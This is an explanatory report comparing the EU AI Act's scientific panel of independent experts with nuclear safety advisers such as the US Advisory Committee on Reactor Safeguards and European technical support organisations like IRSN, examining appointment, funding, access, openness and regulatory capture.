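# Independent expert advice for AI regulators: the EU scientific panel compared with nuclear safety advisory bodies

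## Why do safety regulators seek outside experts?

Governments usually have a regulator supervise a dangerous technology. The regulator sets safety requirements, checks what companies propose to build or sell, and can refuse approval, impose restrictions or issue fines. Many regulators also take technical advice from people outside their ordinary staff, a practice that is decades old in nuclear safety. A standing committee of part-time experts advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, while France, Germany and Belgium have relied on permanent organisations of safety engineers. The European Union adopted a version of the practice for artificial intelligence in June 2026, when it appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the office that supervises the models behind products such as chatbots. There is a long record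 from nuclear safety, but almost none from AI regulation, on whether such bodies give regulators frank technical judgment and whether that judgment depends on the companies or on the government of the day.

### What the regulator's own staff cannot supply

A company that designs a reactor knows more about it than anyone who inspects it afterwards. Its engineers chose the materials, ran the accident simulations, and saw results that were not included in the application. The regulator's staff see mostly what the company submits, plus anything else they think to request, and knowing what to request takes much the same expertise as designing the reactor.

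An AI company holds the training data, the internal test results and the model itself, and a regulator may have none of these until it demands them. But even the company does not fully understand its model. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) was one of the papers prepared for talks in November 2023 between EU governments and the European Parliament on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It contained a draft definition of the riskiest models, on the ground that their outputs may be unknown and poorly understood even at release. Outside experts on a reactor mainly look for what the company left out or got wrong, while those on AI may also have to judge something that nobody yet knows.

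Better-qualified staff would narrow the gap, but they could still have reasons to play down their doubts. Suppose a reviewer doubts one calculation in a reactor application. Pursuing the doubt would mean sending the company another round of questions and delaying the decision by perhaps three months, when her manager has already promised a schedule to someone senior. She may also expect to work in the industry one day, since in a narrow technical field the regulator and the companies hire from the same few university departments. So she describes the doubt as a minor point, or as a matter to settle after licensing. Nothing she writes is false, but the person who signs the decision never learns how worried she was.

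Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the industry it regulates instead of the public's. Bribery can cause this, but so can a long series of small accommodations to the industry. Because each one looks reasonable at the time, capture is hard to notice from inside the regulator. It is also hard to prove from outside, because a regulator that approves an application may have become too lenient or may have received a good application.

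Outside experts can partly protect a regulator from industry pressure. They have no stake in the project's schedule and don't report to the regulator's managers, so they can review the same file as the staff and say how serious a doubt is. But outside review takes time and may duplicate work that the staff did well, and a regulator can use a friendly committee's reputation to defend a weak decision. The experts can also come from the same small professional world as the company's engineers, in which case capture shifts from the staff to the experts. Governments can apply pressure too. A government eager for new reactors or AI investment can press a regulator to approve them without any company asking it to, and advisers whom that government picks and funds are poorly placed to resist.

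### Three ways to organise outside expertise

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that issues nuclear safety standards, described the sources of outside expertise available to regulators in *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (2013). These included statutory support organisations, advisory bodies, universities, research organisations, commercial firms, consultants, other regulators and individual experts. The IAEA has since replaced that guide with *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, but the range of choices is still as wide. Three forms of outside expertise matter for comparing nuclear safety with AI.

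One source of outside advice is a part-time review committee, such as the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which is required by statute. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) write a safety evaluation report on whether a reactor application meets the requirements. The ACRS examines the case and gives its own view directly to the commissioners who head the agency, without going through the staff's managers. But a part-time committee has limited capacity, so its members can question an analysis more easily than they can redo it.

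A technical support organisation (TSO) is a permanent body of scientists and engineers that does safety analysis and research for the regulator. One of its purposes is to redo safety analyses so that the regulator has a second opinion. France's TSO was the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), until the country merged it into its nuclear regulator in 2025. The IAEA's *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* (2018) counts both independent entities and units inside the regulator as TSOs, provided the regulator or the government has designated or recognised them for the job. The same document gives another reason to have a TSO. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011, the IAEA's member states listed technical and scientific support among the things regulators needed to strengthen, and later work stressed finding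 hidden technical and organisational weaknesses before they become regulatory problems. Finding them takes research by full-time staff.

The EU chose an appointed panel, whose members serve as individuals for two-year terms. The European Commission announced their appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide to the panel's legal basis and working methods, a secretariat provides administrative support, and the panel pays rapporteurs (members who each lead one task) and contributors for specific tasks. The panel resembles the ACRS in its part-time membership, but its work looks more like a set of separate assignments than the ACRS's steady review of licence applications. It can also send the regulator a formal warning, called a qualified alert.

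Requirement 20 of the IAEA's general standard on governmental and regulatory frameworks, GSR Part 1, obliges a nuclear regulator to obtain expert advice or services when it needs them. Whatever kind of adviser it uses, the regulator keeps its own responsibilities, so it may reject the advice, and it cannot excuse itself after an accident by saying that the experts approved. It therefore needs enough knowledge of its own to tell good advice from bad, which means outside experts can supplement a competent staff but can hardly replace one.

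The rule gives advisers no veto. This probably makes it easier for them to be frank, because raising a doubt does not by itself halt a billion-dollar project. It also makes them easy to ignore, so their influence has to come from something other than legal power.

### The regulator and its vocabulary in the AI Act

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. A typical example is a model that can write computer code, summarise a contract and answer medical questions. The model's provider is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A firm does not become the provider of another company's model merely by building a customer-service tool on it.

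Systemic risk is the risk that comes with the most capable of these models and could have large effects across the EU. Providers of models classified as having systemic risk must also assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of computer arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips that each sustained a thousand trillion operations a second would pass the threshold in about twelve days.

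A count of operations is only a stand-in for danger, but a regulator can apply it without first settling what a model can do. The negotiators apparently found the exact figure debatable, since the Council of the European Union paper of November 2023 put it at 10^26, which is ten times the final threshold and would have covered fewer models. The same draft let the provider of a model above the threshold argue that the model, exceptionally, posed no systemic risk, and the final Act keeps that option. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, based on factors such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users. Both routes end in a technical dispute in which the provider holds most of the evidence. Reactor reviewers face the same problem, and a panel of experts might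 help the regulator with it.

The EU's regulator for general-purpose AI models is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. In their 2023 papers, the negotiators described it as the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on such models, and they wanted it to have a strong link with the scientific community. A separate AI Board of member-state representatives advises the Commission. The AI Office's place inside the Commission matters for independence, because the Commission both enforces the rules on AI models and has industrial and political aims for European AI.

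### Did the EU copy a nuclear model?

The documents that show the panel taking shape give no sign that it was modelled on nuclear advisory bodies. A Council of the European Union paper of 17 October 2023 described possible compromises on general-purpose models and governance but offered no draft articles on them. A second paper, six weeks later in November, included draft articles on how the Commission would choose the experts, what they would do and when they could raise an alert. It gave the panel's purpose as "to integrate the scientific community". The existing structures it referred to were European: the rules for market surveillance of products, the law on online platforms, a joint supercomputing programme and a network of AI testing facilities. It did not mention a nuclear committee or institute.

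The final law is no different on this point. The phrase about the scientific community remains in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, in the copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Recital 163* explains the panel's role in monitoring and alerts without citing any nuclear precedent. A drafter may have had the ACRS in mind without recording it, but on this evidence the comparison between the panel and the nuclear bodies comes from analysts.

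Even analysts have drawn the comparison with nuclear regulation only loosely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and places the AI Act among the initiatives that draw on other frameworks, such as product safety law. Some of the 43 treat the NRC as a possible blueprint for an AI regulator. Hatz reports lessons from these works about a single oversight body, deep expertise within the regulator, monitoring from development through deployment, and private auditors, but none about standing committees of outside experts.

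*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level cognitive abilities. It suggests appointing technical experts to the project's board in the way that the NRC and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons facilities, appoint theirs. It also points to a difficulty: people agree far less about what counts as expertise in AI, especially in its large-scale risks, than about expertise in nuclear safety.

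The comparison with nuclear safety bodies may be useful even if EU policymakers did not intend it. Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, since learning that a nuclear practice would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right for advisory bodies. Software changes faster than reactors do, and private companies now dominate AI development, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology. Particular nuclear arrangements may therefore not work for AI, but the problem they addressed remains, because the regulator still knows less than the company and its own staff still have reasons to keep quiet.

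### Five tests of an advisory body

The label "independent" is weak evidence that a committee will give candid advice. Five tests provide better evidence, but they only check whether the conditions allow candour, so a committee could pass all five and still be timid.

1. Who appoints the experts, and who can dismiss them? People who owe their place to the regulator have a reason not to embarrass it. Under *Article 68* of the AI Act the Commission selects the panel, and the Commission is also the institution that the panel advises.

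2. Who pays them? Industry money raises the obvious doubt. Public money raises a quieter one, because whoever sets a budget can cut it. The amount matters as well: an expert on token pay may give a weekend to a problem that needs a month, and has to earn a living elsewhere, possibly from the industry in question.

3. What can they see? Experts without the company's data can review only a summary of it. The EU panel has no power of its own to demand documents from a provider. It can ask the Commission to issue an information request, and the AI Office may refuse.

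4. Can they act on their own initiative? A regulator that controls the agenda never has to contradict its advisers. It can just ask them about something else.

5. Does the public see the advice, and must the regulator answer it? Confidential advice can disappear without anyone outside knowing that it existed. Published advice is harder to bury, but a regulator may still pass over it in silence. A duty to reply obliges the regulator to give reasons that others can check, and it does so without taking the decision out of the regulator's hands.

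The tests can conflict. Companies share trade secrets more willingly with experts who cannot publish them, so better access may mean less openness. A full-time salary lets experts study a subject in more depth but makes them dependent on whoever pays it. In AI the sharpest conflict is probably over appointment, because many of the people with experience of the most capable models work for the companies that build them. A rule that excludes everyone with ties to a provider protects the panel's independence but may also exclude some of the people who would know what to ask.

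## How does the US reactor safety committee work?

The ACRS must review every application to build or operate a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, and it must report in public. Congress imposed both duties in 1957, a year after the government approved a reactor despite the committee's doubts and refused to release the report that contained them.

### The Michigan reactor

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, was responsible for both regulating and promoting nuclear power. It had set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee in 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller, who later called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop." A second committee, on reactor sites, followed in 1950, and the AEC merged the two in 1953 to form the ACRS. The new committee had no basis in statute, and its reports were internal papers.

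*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) describes what happened when one of those papers became inconvenient. (Meserve is a former chairman of the NRC, and the report is sympathetic to the committee.) In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium of utilities that included Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor in Michigan. The reactor would be cooled by liquid sodium and would produce more nuclear fuel than it burned. The ACRS told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It doubted that the company could resolve this on its proposed schedule, and recommended that the AEC expand its own breeder experiments to get more data.

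The committee had found that nobody yet knew enough about the reactor, but it had not identified a particular defect. An agency that wants to approve a project can discount a lack of knowledge more easily than a specific defect like a cracked pipe.

Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, passed the safety committee's conclusions to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the committee of both houses of Congress that oversaw the agency. The Joint Committee demanded the report. The AEC resisted, arguing that the advice was "predecisional", meaning that it was part of a decision not yet made, and then offered to hand over the report if Congress kept it confidential. The Joint Committee refused. The governor of Michigan also asked for the report, and the AEC turned him down.

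On 2 August 1956 the AEC voted three to one to issue a construction permit, with Murray against. The company had already agreed to run tests, and the AEC called the permit "conditional" because the company had to resolve the open safety questions before it could get an operating licence. The condition was real, but a regulator finds it much harder to refuse a licence for a finished reactor than for one that hasn't been built. Michigan labour unions challenged the permit but failed to stop construction.

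### The 1957 law

The Joint Committee's staff then studied whether Congress should write the ACRS into law and publish its reports. The AEC objected that publication might make the committee less candid. The staff thought it unreasonable to assume that experts would change the substance of their findings merely because the public would read them. At hearings in March 1957, an executive of the insurer Liberty Mutual worried that public controversy might deter people from serving on the committee. General Electric's representative favoured publication, and the American Public Power Association called the AEC's secrecy paternalistic.

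The Michigan case partly supported each side. The committee had been blunt in a report that it expected to stay internal, which fits the AEC's view that privacy helps candour. But the report's only visible effect on the vote was the word "conditional", and Congress learned of the report only because one commissioner broke with the others. The committee was candid in 1956 but lacked influence, and publication was a remedy for that.

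Congress passed Public Law 85-256 later in 1957, as part of a package on insurance against reactor accidents. The law made the ACRS a statutory body and required it to review reactor licence applications. It also required the AEC to make the committee's reports public, except where security classification prevented this. The AEC could still license a reactor despite the committee's concerns, but the public could now read those concerns in the unclassified reports.

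### The 1962 amendment

The AEC read the new law as requiring ACRS review of every new application and every change to a permit or licence. Reactors need many such changes during construction and operation. The Joint Committee's staff found that even a minor change to a technical specification could trigger the full procedure, and that applicants had to present the same material twice, first to the AEC's staff and then to the ACRS. An AEC study pointed out that ACRS members had main jobs elsewhere and should not spend their limited time on small matters.

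Almost everyone agreed that the committee should see fewer changes, but it was harder to settle who would choose which ones. Frank Gifford, the ACRS chairman, said that the committee did not want to consider "the thread of every nut and bolt", but did want the chance to review every substantial change. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric's reactor business, wanted the committee to decide what to review. He argued that the ACRS existed to check the staff's work, and that it would be a doubtful check if the staff could decide when to submit to it.

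Congress still gave the AEC the choice. Under Public Law 87-615, passed in August 1962, the committee reviews an amendment only if the agency refers it. A commissioner had testified that the AEC would keep sending the committee all the changes informally, so the law may have seemed a small concession, but it left that practice to the agency's discretion.

### What the law requires today

Sections 29 and 182b of the Atomic Energy Act govern the committee. Section 182b, which appears in the U.S. Code under *License applications*, requires the committee to review each application for a construction permit or operating licence for a commercial power reactor or certain testing facilities. Other applications, including amendments, go to the committee only when the NRC refers them. The committee must write a report on each application it reviews, and the report becomes part of the application's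 public record.

Section 29 is broader. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation*, requires the committee to review safety studies and applications referred to it, advise on the hazards of "proposed or existing" reactors and on proposed safety standards, and do whatever else the commissioners ask.

Some of the committee's other work has a weaker legal basis. Applications to renew an operating reactor's licence go to the ACRS under an NRC regulation (eCFR, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*). The NRC can amend that regulation, or grant exemptions from it, without going to Congress.

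The committee also has less freedom to choose its subjects than section 29 might suggest. A 2025 executive order required the NRC to reduce the committee's functions to the legal minimum, and the ACRS's *Bylaws* (2026) now limit its regular work to proposed reactors and proposed standards. The committee advises on the hazards of existing plants when the commissioners direct it to. This is a debatable reading of the statute, which mentions existing and proposed reactors in the same phrase.

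### One review from start to finish

In 2023, the company Kairos Power received a construction permit for Hermes, a small test reactor. For an application like this, the NRC's staff first review the application and write up their findings in a draft safety evaluation report. They work largely requirement by requirement, checking, for example, that the company has shown that a component will withstand the load required by the rules. The ACRS then reviews the draft. It starts from the plant as a whole, asking which features matter most for safety and how the parts behave together.

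Subcommittees do most of the detailed work, and they may start before the draft is ready. Any two members make a quorum. They gather information, question the NRC's staff and the applicant, and can call on outside consultants for subjects that no member knows well. For Hermes, the subcommittee met five times, for about 53 hours. Bowen and colleagues report that when Kairos later applied to build Hermes 2, which used the same type of reactor, the subcommittee needed only three meetings and about 19 hours. A subcommittee prepares the case and recommends what the full committee should do, but it cannot speak for the ACRS.

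The full committee normally meets ten times a year, and a majority of its current members must take part. Members of the public may speak or send written statements. The committee then works through a draft letter in open session, unless the letter involves material that the law allows it to withhold. Before that session, the draft generally stays within the committee, its consultants and its support staff, but the NRC's staff or the applicant may check it for trade secrets and factual mistakes. The bylaws bar them from using this check to comment on the substance. Engineers can disagree about what counts as a factual mistake, so the check probably leaves them a little room to argue.

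A major decision needs a majority of all current members. A member who disagrees must first try to persuade the others, and can then attach written comments to the committee's letter. Other members may endorse these comments, and readers can see that the committee was split. If the committee decides that a subject doesn't need a letter, a member who thinks this leaves a safety problem unaddressed may write to the commissioners or the staff in a personal capacity, but may not use the committee's resources to prepare the technical case.

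The letter goes to the commissioners or to the senior manager of the NRC's staff, and the public can read it. In its letter on Hermes, the committee recommended that the NRC issue the permit without changing the staff's report, and it listed novel features of the design that would need attention when Kairos applied for an operating licence. When a letter recommends changes, the staff publish a reply that explains what they will do or why they disagree, though neither section 29 nor section 182b requires one. After the ACRS reviewed the licences for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the staff explained why they would address the committee's point about debris inside the containment building in a different way.

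The staff then complete the final safety evaluation report. After this report and a separate environmental review are finished, the case moves to the hearing stage, and the commissioners decide whether to issue the permit or licence. They also make the final decision if the ACRS and the staff still disagree.

The committee sees much of this evidence through the NRC. Neither section gives it its own power to demand documents from an applicant, whereas the NRC can require further written statements at any time before a licence expires. The EU's scientific panel must also ask its regulator to compel a company. The ACRS has more leverage in practice, because the law requires a public report on every new power reactor. An applicant that doesn't answer the members' questions risks a published letter like the one the AEC withheld in 1956.

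### Who the members are

Section 29 allows the committee up to fifteen members. The NRC's commissioners appoint them to four-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. Under the agency's internal directive, *Use of Advisory Committee Members* (2023), the NRC advertises for candidates, a screening panel assesses them, and the commissioners choose. The committee may also submit recommendations. The commissioners closely control the process. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), an April 2026 memorandum from the NRC's secretary, records that they approved even the advertisement for one new member.

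Like the EU panel, the ACRS is appointed by the people it advises. The commissioners also approve reappointments and early terminations, and section 29 does not limit the grounds on which they can dismiss a member. This dependence matters less than it might, because the committee mostly criticizes the staff's analysis, and the staff do not control appointments.

The commissioners are political appointees. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and under the U.S. Code no more than three of the five may belong to the same party. These rules were designed to spread appointments over more than one administration. They protect the committee only to the extent that they protect the commissioners.

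The members elect their own chairman each year by secret ballot, and nobody can hold the post for more than two years in a row. But an executive director employed by the NRC manages the committee's staff, and no meeting can take place unless a designated federal officer has approved the agenda and attends. That officer, who is the executive director or a delegate, also has to keep the discussion within the law, executive directives and the commissioners' guidance. Much of this is standard for a US federal advisory committee, but it means that an official of the agency under review can decide that a topic is out of scope.

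The NRC's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment* (2026) seeks committee members who can work about 100 days a year, and limits them to 130 paid days. The limit exists because members are special government employees, a class of federal worker whom the agency does not expect to employ for more than 130 days in any 365. This status allows them to keep another job. The NRC's personnel chief can approve extra days.

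The notice invites candidates from industry, universities, laboratories and regulators, and states that they may have financial interests in the nuclear business. Careers in the field often span all of these. When the NRC (2026) announced the appointment of Annie Kammerer, an expert on earthquake hazards, she had worked at the NRC for seven years, consulted for the commercial nuclear industry and national laboratories, and held a post with the US Army's engineers. Members with this kind of background know how each side works, but they also belong to the same small professional community as the people whose work they review.

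### The conflict-of-interest rules

The NRC therefore relies more on managing experts' industry ties than on finding experts who have none. ACRS members are federal employees, so criminal conflict-of-interest laws apply to them, and an NRC regulation forbids them to own securities issued by certain nuclear companies. A new member may have to sell shares or give up contracts and grants before joining. Members disclose their finances on appointment and take ethics training and update their disclosures every year. They may not pass non-public information from their committee work to an employer or client.

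Recusal deals with the conflicts of interest that remain. A member must stand aside when the committee reviews work that he or she did outside it. A member who has consulted on the fuel for a new reactor, for example, may still ask factual questions, correct a colleague's misunderstanding and offer technical insights during the review. She may not criticise or endorse the work, suggest changes to the committee's letter or vote on it, and the letter should disclose her recusal. The committee can therefore still draw on her knowledge, which matters when perhaps only three members understand the fuel. But she can also shape what her colleagues take to be the facts, and no rule can fully separate providing information from influencing the review.

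Two features soften the rules further. Members are responsible for identifying their own conflicts, although the NRC's ethics lawyers can confirm whether one exists. The ACRS chairman can also waive the recusal restrictions for a member in writing after consulting the NRC's lawyers, and the NRC's chairman can do the same for the ACRS chairman. A waiver may be sensible when the only available specialist has a remote interest, but whoever grants it also wants the committee's work done.

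### Who pays

Bowen and colleagues collected the committee's resources for four fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | Members | Support staff (full-time equivalent) | Full committee meetings | Subcommittee meetings | Reports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 14 | 33 | 10 | 61 | 30 | $6.0 million |
| 2017 | 14 | 30 | 10 | 62 | 29 | $6.3 million |
| 2020 | 10 | 25 | 12 | 43 | 30 | $5.5 million |
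| 2023 | 12 | 23 | 10 | 47 | 22 | $5.4 million |

In fiscal 2023, 12 members and 23 full-time-equivalent staff produced 22 reports for $5.4 million, an average of about $245,000 each. The work per report varies widely, since one review may take a couple of meetings and another dozens. The support staff shrank by almost a third between 2014 and 2023, before the 2025 executive order.

Support staff accounted for $3.96 million, nearly three quarters of the committee's 2023 spending. The members together received $836,000, or about $70,000 each. For a member who worked the 100 days that the NRC asks for, that is roughly $700 a day. This is enough for members to give the work serious attention, but too little to replace a senior engineer's full salary, so a member who is not retired will probably need other work.

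Much of this money comes from the industry. The NRC charges fees to companies that hold or seek its licences, and the fees set for fiscal 2026 cover nearly all of its costs, according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust* (2026). That page is a rough summary of federal notices, and its title wrongly calls the ACRS unpaid, but it describes the general arrangement. The fees support the NRC's budget as a whole. The ACRS charges its costs to broad headings in that budget, such as operating reactors or new reactors, and does not bill the company whose application it is reviewing.

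If the ACRS billed applicants directly, it would depend for income on the companies it questions. If Kairos had paid for the committee's review of Hermes, each extra meeting would have added to the company's invoice, and Kairos might reasonably have asked what it was getting for its money. Under the present arrangement, no applicant can reduce the committee's income by withdrawing its application, and the committee earns nothing extra by accommodating applicants.

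An applicant still pays for a long review in other ways. The NRC charges it for the hours agency staff spend preparing for the committee and responding to it, and the applicant's own engineers have to attend. Bowen and colleagues could not find public figures for either cost, which they think may exceed the committee's own budget. The industry therefore has a financial interest in fewer ACRS reviews, even though no single company pays the reviewers. The committee itself depends on the NRC, which manages its money, and on Congress, which sets the agency's budget.

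### How open the meetings are

In fiscal years 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023 combined, 54.9% of ACRS meetings were fully open to the public. Another 38.4% were partly closed, with an open session followed by a closed one on proprietary information, usually a company's commercial secrets. Only 6.7% were fully closed. Bowen and colleagues found data only for those four years, so the figures show the general pattern but don't establish a trend.

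A public meeting can attract people with a direct stake in the decision. In September 2025 the committee discussed the restart of Palisades, a Michigan nuclear plant that had shut down in 2022, and the cracks in its steam generator tubes. People from Michigan phoned in with concerns. The members consider such statements but usually do not respond to them immediately. Nineteen days later the committee published a letter in which it found the restart plan sound and advised the staff on how to handle the cracking.

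The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires full committee meetings to be open to the public. The Act does not apply to subcommittees, whose meetings are open as a matter of policy. The 2026 bylaws also let a member or subcommittee meet the NRC's staff in closed session to gather information, including on predecisional matters, the same category the AEC used to withhold the Michigan report. Staff may well answer more frankly in private, but the public cannot hear those answers. Any advice that results must still go through the full committee and into a letter, which the NRC must publish unless the law restricts it.

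## What do Europe's nuclear technical support organisations do?

A technical support organisation (TSO) can redo a company's safety calculation, which a part-time committee such as the ACRS rarely has time to do. It uses its own simulation software. TSOs in the larger countries also run laboratories that can test whether the software models the physics correctly. The IAEA reserves the term for a unit, department or institute that maintains its expertise over the long term, so a pool of individual experts does not qualify.

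Suppose an operator, the company that runs a nuclear plant, calculates that if a large coolant pipe broke, the pressure inside the containment building (the concrete shell around the reactor) would peak at 4.2 bar. The building can withstand 5 bar. A committee member might ask why the operator assumed that both sets of cooling sprays would work. A TSO's engineers can model the plant themselves from the design data and run the model on their own code (a large simulation program) with one set of sprays switched off. If they get a peak of 4.9 bar, the design still passes, but its safety margin falls from 0.8 bar to 0.1 bar. This gives the regulator a specific result to raise with the operator, which the committee member's question alone could not.

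Severe accidents are too rare to provide much data for checking the second code's accuracy, so TSOs do experiments. The *Rapport annuel 2023* of IRSN, France's TSO, describes three experimental projects: CABRI, on how fuel withstands a sudden surge in the nuclear reaction; PASTIS, on passive safety systems, which need no pumps; and MACUMBA, on how well concrete walls confine radioactive material. IRSN began developing ASTEC, a code for simulating severe accidents, in the late 1990s.

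Research can also find mistakes that recalculation would miss. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the dyke at the Blayais nuclear plant in south-west France. The water flooded the basements of two of the four reactors and damaged pumps and other safety equipment. French coastal plants were supposed to withstand a flood expected once in 10,000 years on average, but sea-level records don't go back nearly that far. The storm led France to re-examine how it estimated extreme sea levels. A TSO that had repeated the operator's calculation by the same method would presumably have reached the same result.

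This work costs far more than an advisory committee. In 2022 IRSN spent €82.7 million supporting the French nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), according to a briefing from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. That support was about a quarter of the institute's activity, and it cost more than ten times as much as the whole ACRS does in a year.

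### One assessment from start to finish

The French, German and Belgian TSOs began comparing their methods in 1999 and agreed a common guide in 2004. In 2006 they founded the European Technical Safety Organisations Network (ETSON), which took over the guide. ETSON's *Safety Assessment Guide* (2013) explains step by step how to carry out a safety assessment. The network has since revised it, as Uwe Stoll noted in a welcome message on the ETSON website.

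In 2023, IRSN examined how the containment buildings of France's 1,300-megawatt reactors would behave if the reactors ran for more than 40 years. Under the ETSON procedure, the TSO starts an assessment of this kind by reviewing the regulator's request. It checks that the question is clear and within its remit, that it has the right people, and that the operator's file is complete enough to assess. It also checks whether anyone has misjudged how much the question matters for safety.

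One named person then plans the work by splitting the question into parts, assigning specialists to each part, and listing what the operator still has to supply. For an ageing containment building, the parts might include the condition of the concrete, the building's leak rate, and the pressure it would face in an accident.

The specialists do the calculations and stay in contact with the operator throughout. They don't have to agree with it, but they should find out exactly what any disagreement is about, whether a measurement, an assumption or the physics. Under the guide, they should also analyse the risks the plant may face, not just check that it complies with the rules. In the United States, the ACRS provides much of that broader view.

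People who did not do the original work then verify it, and managers check that the report answers the regulator's question. The report gives the operator's position as well as the TSO's, the limits of the assessment, and the TSO's recommendations. The most important recommendations should stand out, and none should prescribe a particular design or technical solution. For example, the TSO may conclude that a wall needs to be stronger, but it should leave the operator to work out how. This keeps responsibility for the plant with the operator and means the TSO won't later have to judge its own design.

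The TSO delivers the report to the regulator, which makes the decision. ETSON's procedure ends there and does not require publication. IRSN did publish opinions, including fifteen in 2023 on the EPR2, the reactor design that France plans to build. It sent ASN 398 opinions and technical reports that year, compared with the ACRS's 22 reports in fiscal 2023. The totals are not directly comparable, since many IRSN opinions probably dealt with a single technical point, but they suggest that a permanent staff can examine much more.

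When engineers inside a TSO disagree, the IAEA advises recording the different views and any lack of consensus, and having senior managers help resolve difficult cases. The final report may mention the disagreement "if needed". This guidance doesn't give TSO engineers the right that ACRS members have to attach dissenting comments to their committee's public letter. The organisation gives one opinion, and its managers decide how much of the disagreement the regulator will see.

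### Four organisations

France, Germany, Belgium and Finland organise this work quite differently. The IAEA collected figures for 2015 on a common basis:

| TSO | Legal form and owner | Funding | Permanent staff | Budget | Share spent on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSN, France | Public body of the French state | Public and private | 1,624 | €280 million | 41% |
| GRS, Germany | Non-profit company owned mainly by the federal government and technical inspection associations | Public and private | 350 | €60 million | 54% |
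| Bel V, Belgium | Non-profit foundation set up by the nuclear regulator | Private | 80 | €12 million | 10% |
| VTT, Finland | Research company owned by the Finnish state | Public and private | 200 | €20 million | 72% |

The figures for VTT cover only its work on nuclear and radiation safety, which is a small part of a general research institute.

IRSN was the largest of the four until France merged it into the regulator in 2025. The ministries for ecological transition, the armed forces, energy, research and health supervised it jointly. It had 1,783 employees at the end of 2023. IRSN's *Rapport financier 2023* (2024) records receipts of €293.6 million, of which €179.3 million (61%) was a state subsidy and €61.1 million was a compulsory contribution from the operators of nuclear installations. An operator that disliked an IRSN opinion could not reduce its payment. IRSN also had no reason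 to seek more from the operators, because when the contribution brought in €55,000 too much in 2023, it handed the excess to the state.

This protected IRSN from the industry better than from the government. During 2023 the state froze an extra €0.9 million of the subsidy, about 0.5% of the total, and in December it released the same amount from a reserve. There is no sign that the freeze was related to any of IRSN's opinions, but the government could also freeze a large sum in the middle of a year.

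Germany's GRS supports the federal environment ministry, which supervises nuclear safety. GRS is a non-profit company, but it is partly owned by the TÜVs, technical inspection associations that also sell testing and certification to industry.

Bel V is closest to its regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control, which created it to take over the work of an earlier inspection body, AVN. Operators pay for Bel V's inspections and reviews, but they cannot switch to another body if they dislike the result. Its small size is probably a bigger limitation than its source of funding. Its research budget was about €1.2 million, ten percent of its total budget, compared with about €115 million at France's IRSN. With so little research money, Bel V has to get much of its software and experimental data from others.

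The share of research in VTT's work suggests that Finland's regulator, STUK, uses VTT more for studies and special analyses than for routine review. VTT also does research for companies, including nuclear ones. Of the four organisations, it is the most likely to do work for the regulator and work for industry in the same building.

### Working for the regulator and the industry

A TSO may have the only laboratory in the country that can do a certain test. Doing the test for an operator gives the TSO a customer that it may later have to criticise, but refusing would leave expensive equipment idle and might force the operator to go abroad.

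The IAEA sets out four rules for a technical support organisation (TSO) that works for both the regulator and operators. The TSO should not do the same analysis for both sides, and it should use different people, equipment, and software or methods for each. If it reviews a new plant for the regulator, it may not help the applicant get its licence. It should also tell the regulator in advance about its work for operators.

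If an operator pays a technical support organisation (TSO) to test a new pipe alloy, and the regulator later asks the same TSO whether the alloy is safe, the engineers who did the tests must stay out of the second job. The new team should ideally use a different test rig as well, because a badly calibrated instrument would mislead both teams in the same way. But the country may have only one suitable rig. The IAEA accepts that TSOs in many areas use the same software and methods for operators and regulators, but asks that they at least use separate teams.

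According to a hearing record from the Assemblée nationale, France kept expert work for the state separate from expert work for operators. But the legal status of IRSN, the French TSO, allowed it to sell operators some services, including licences for its simulation codes. Sharing codes could weaken IRSN's second opinion even though different people did the work for each side. If an operator and the TSO use the same code, an error in it can give both the same wrong answer, which will look like confirmation.

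In 2023 IRSN earned €28.8 million from sales, only about a tenth of its receipts. Almost half of that, €14 million, came from standard services such as training and the badges that measure workers' radiation doses, which have little to do with judging a reactor design. Research contracts brought in €5.5 million. A speaker at a later Assemblée nationale hearing said that, apart from the income, the main purpose of the paid services was to help maintain IRSN's skills and technical facilities. That is a reasonable defence, but it implies that an institute that could easily do without the fees might still depend on industrial work to keep its engineers in practice.

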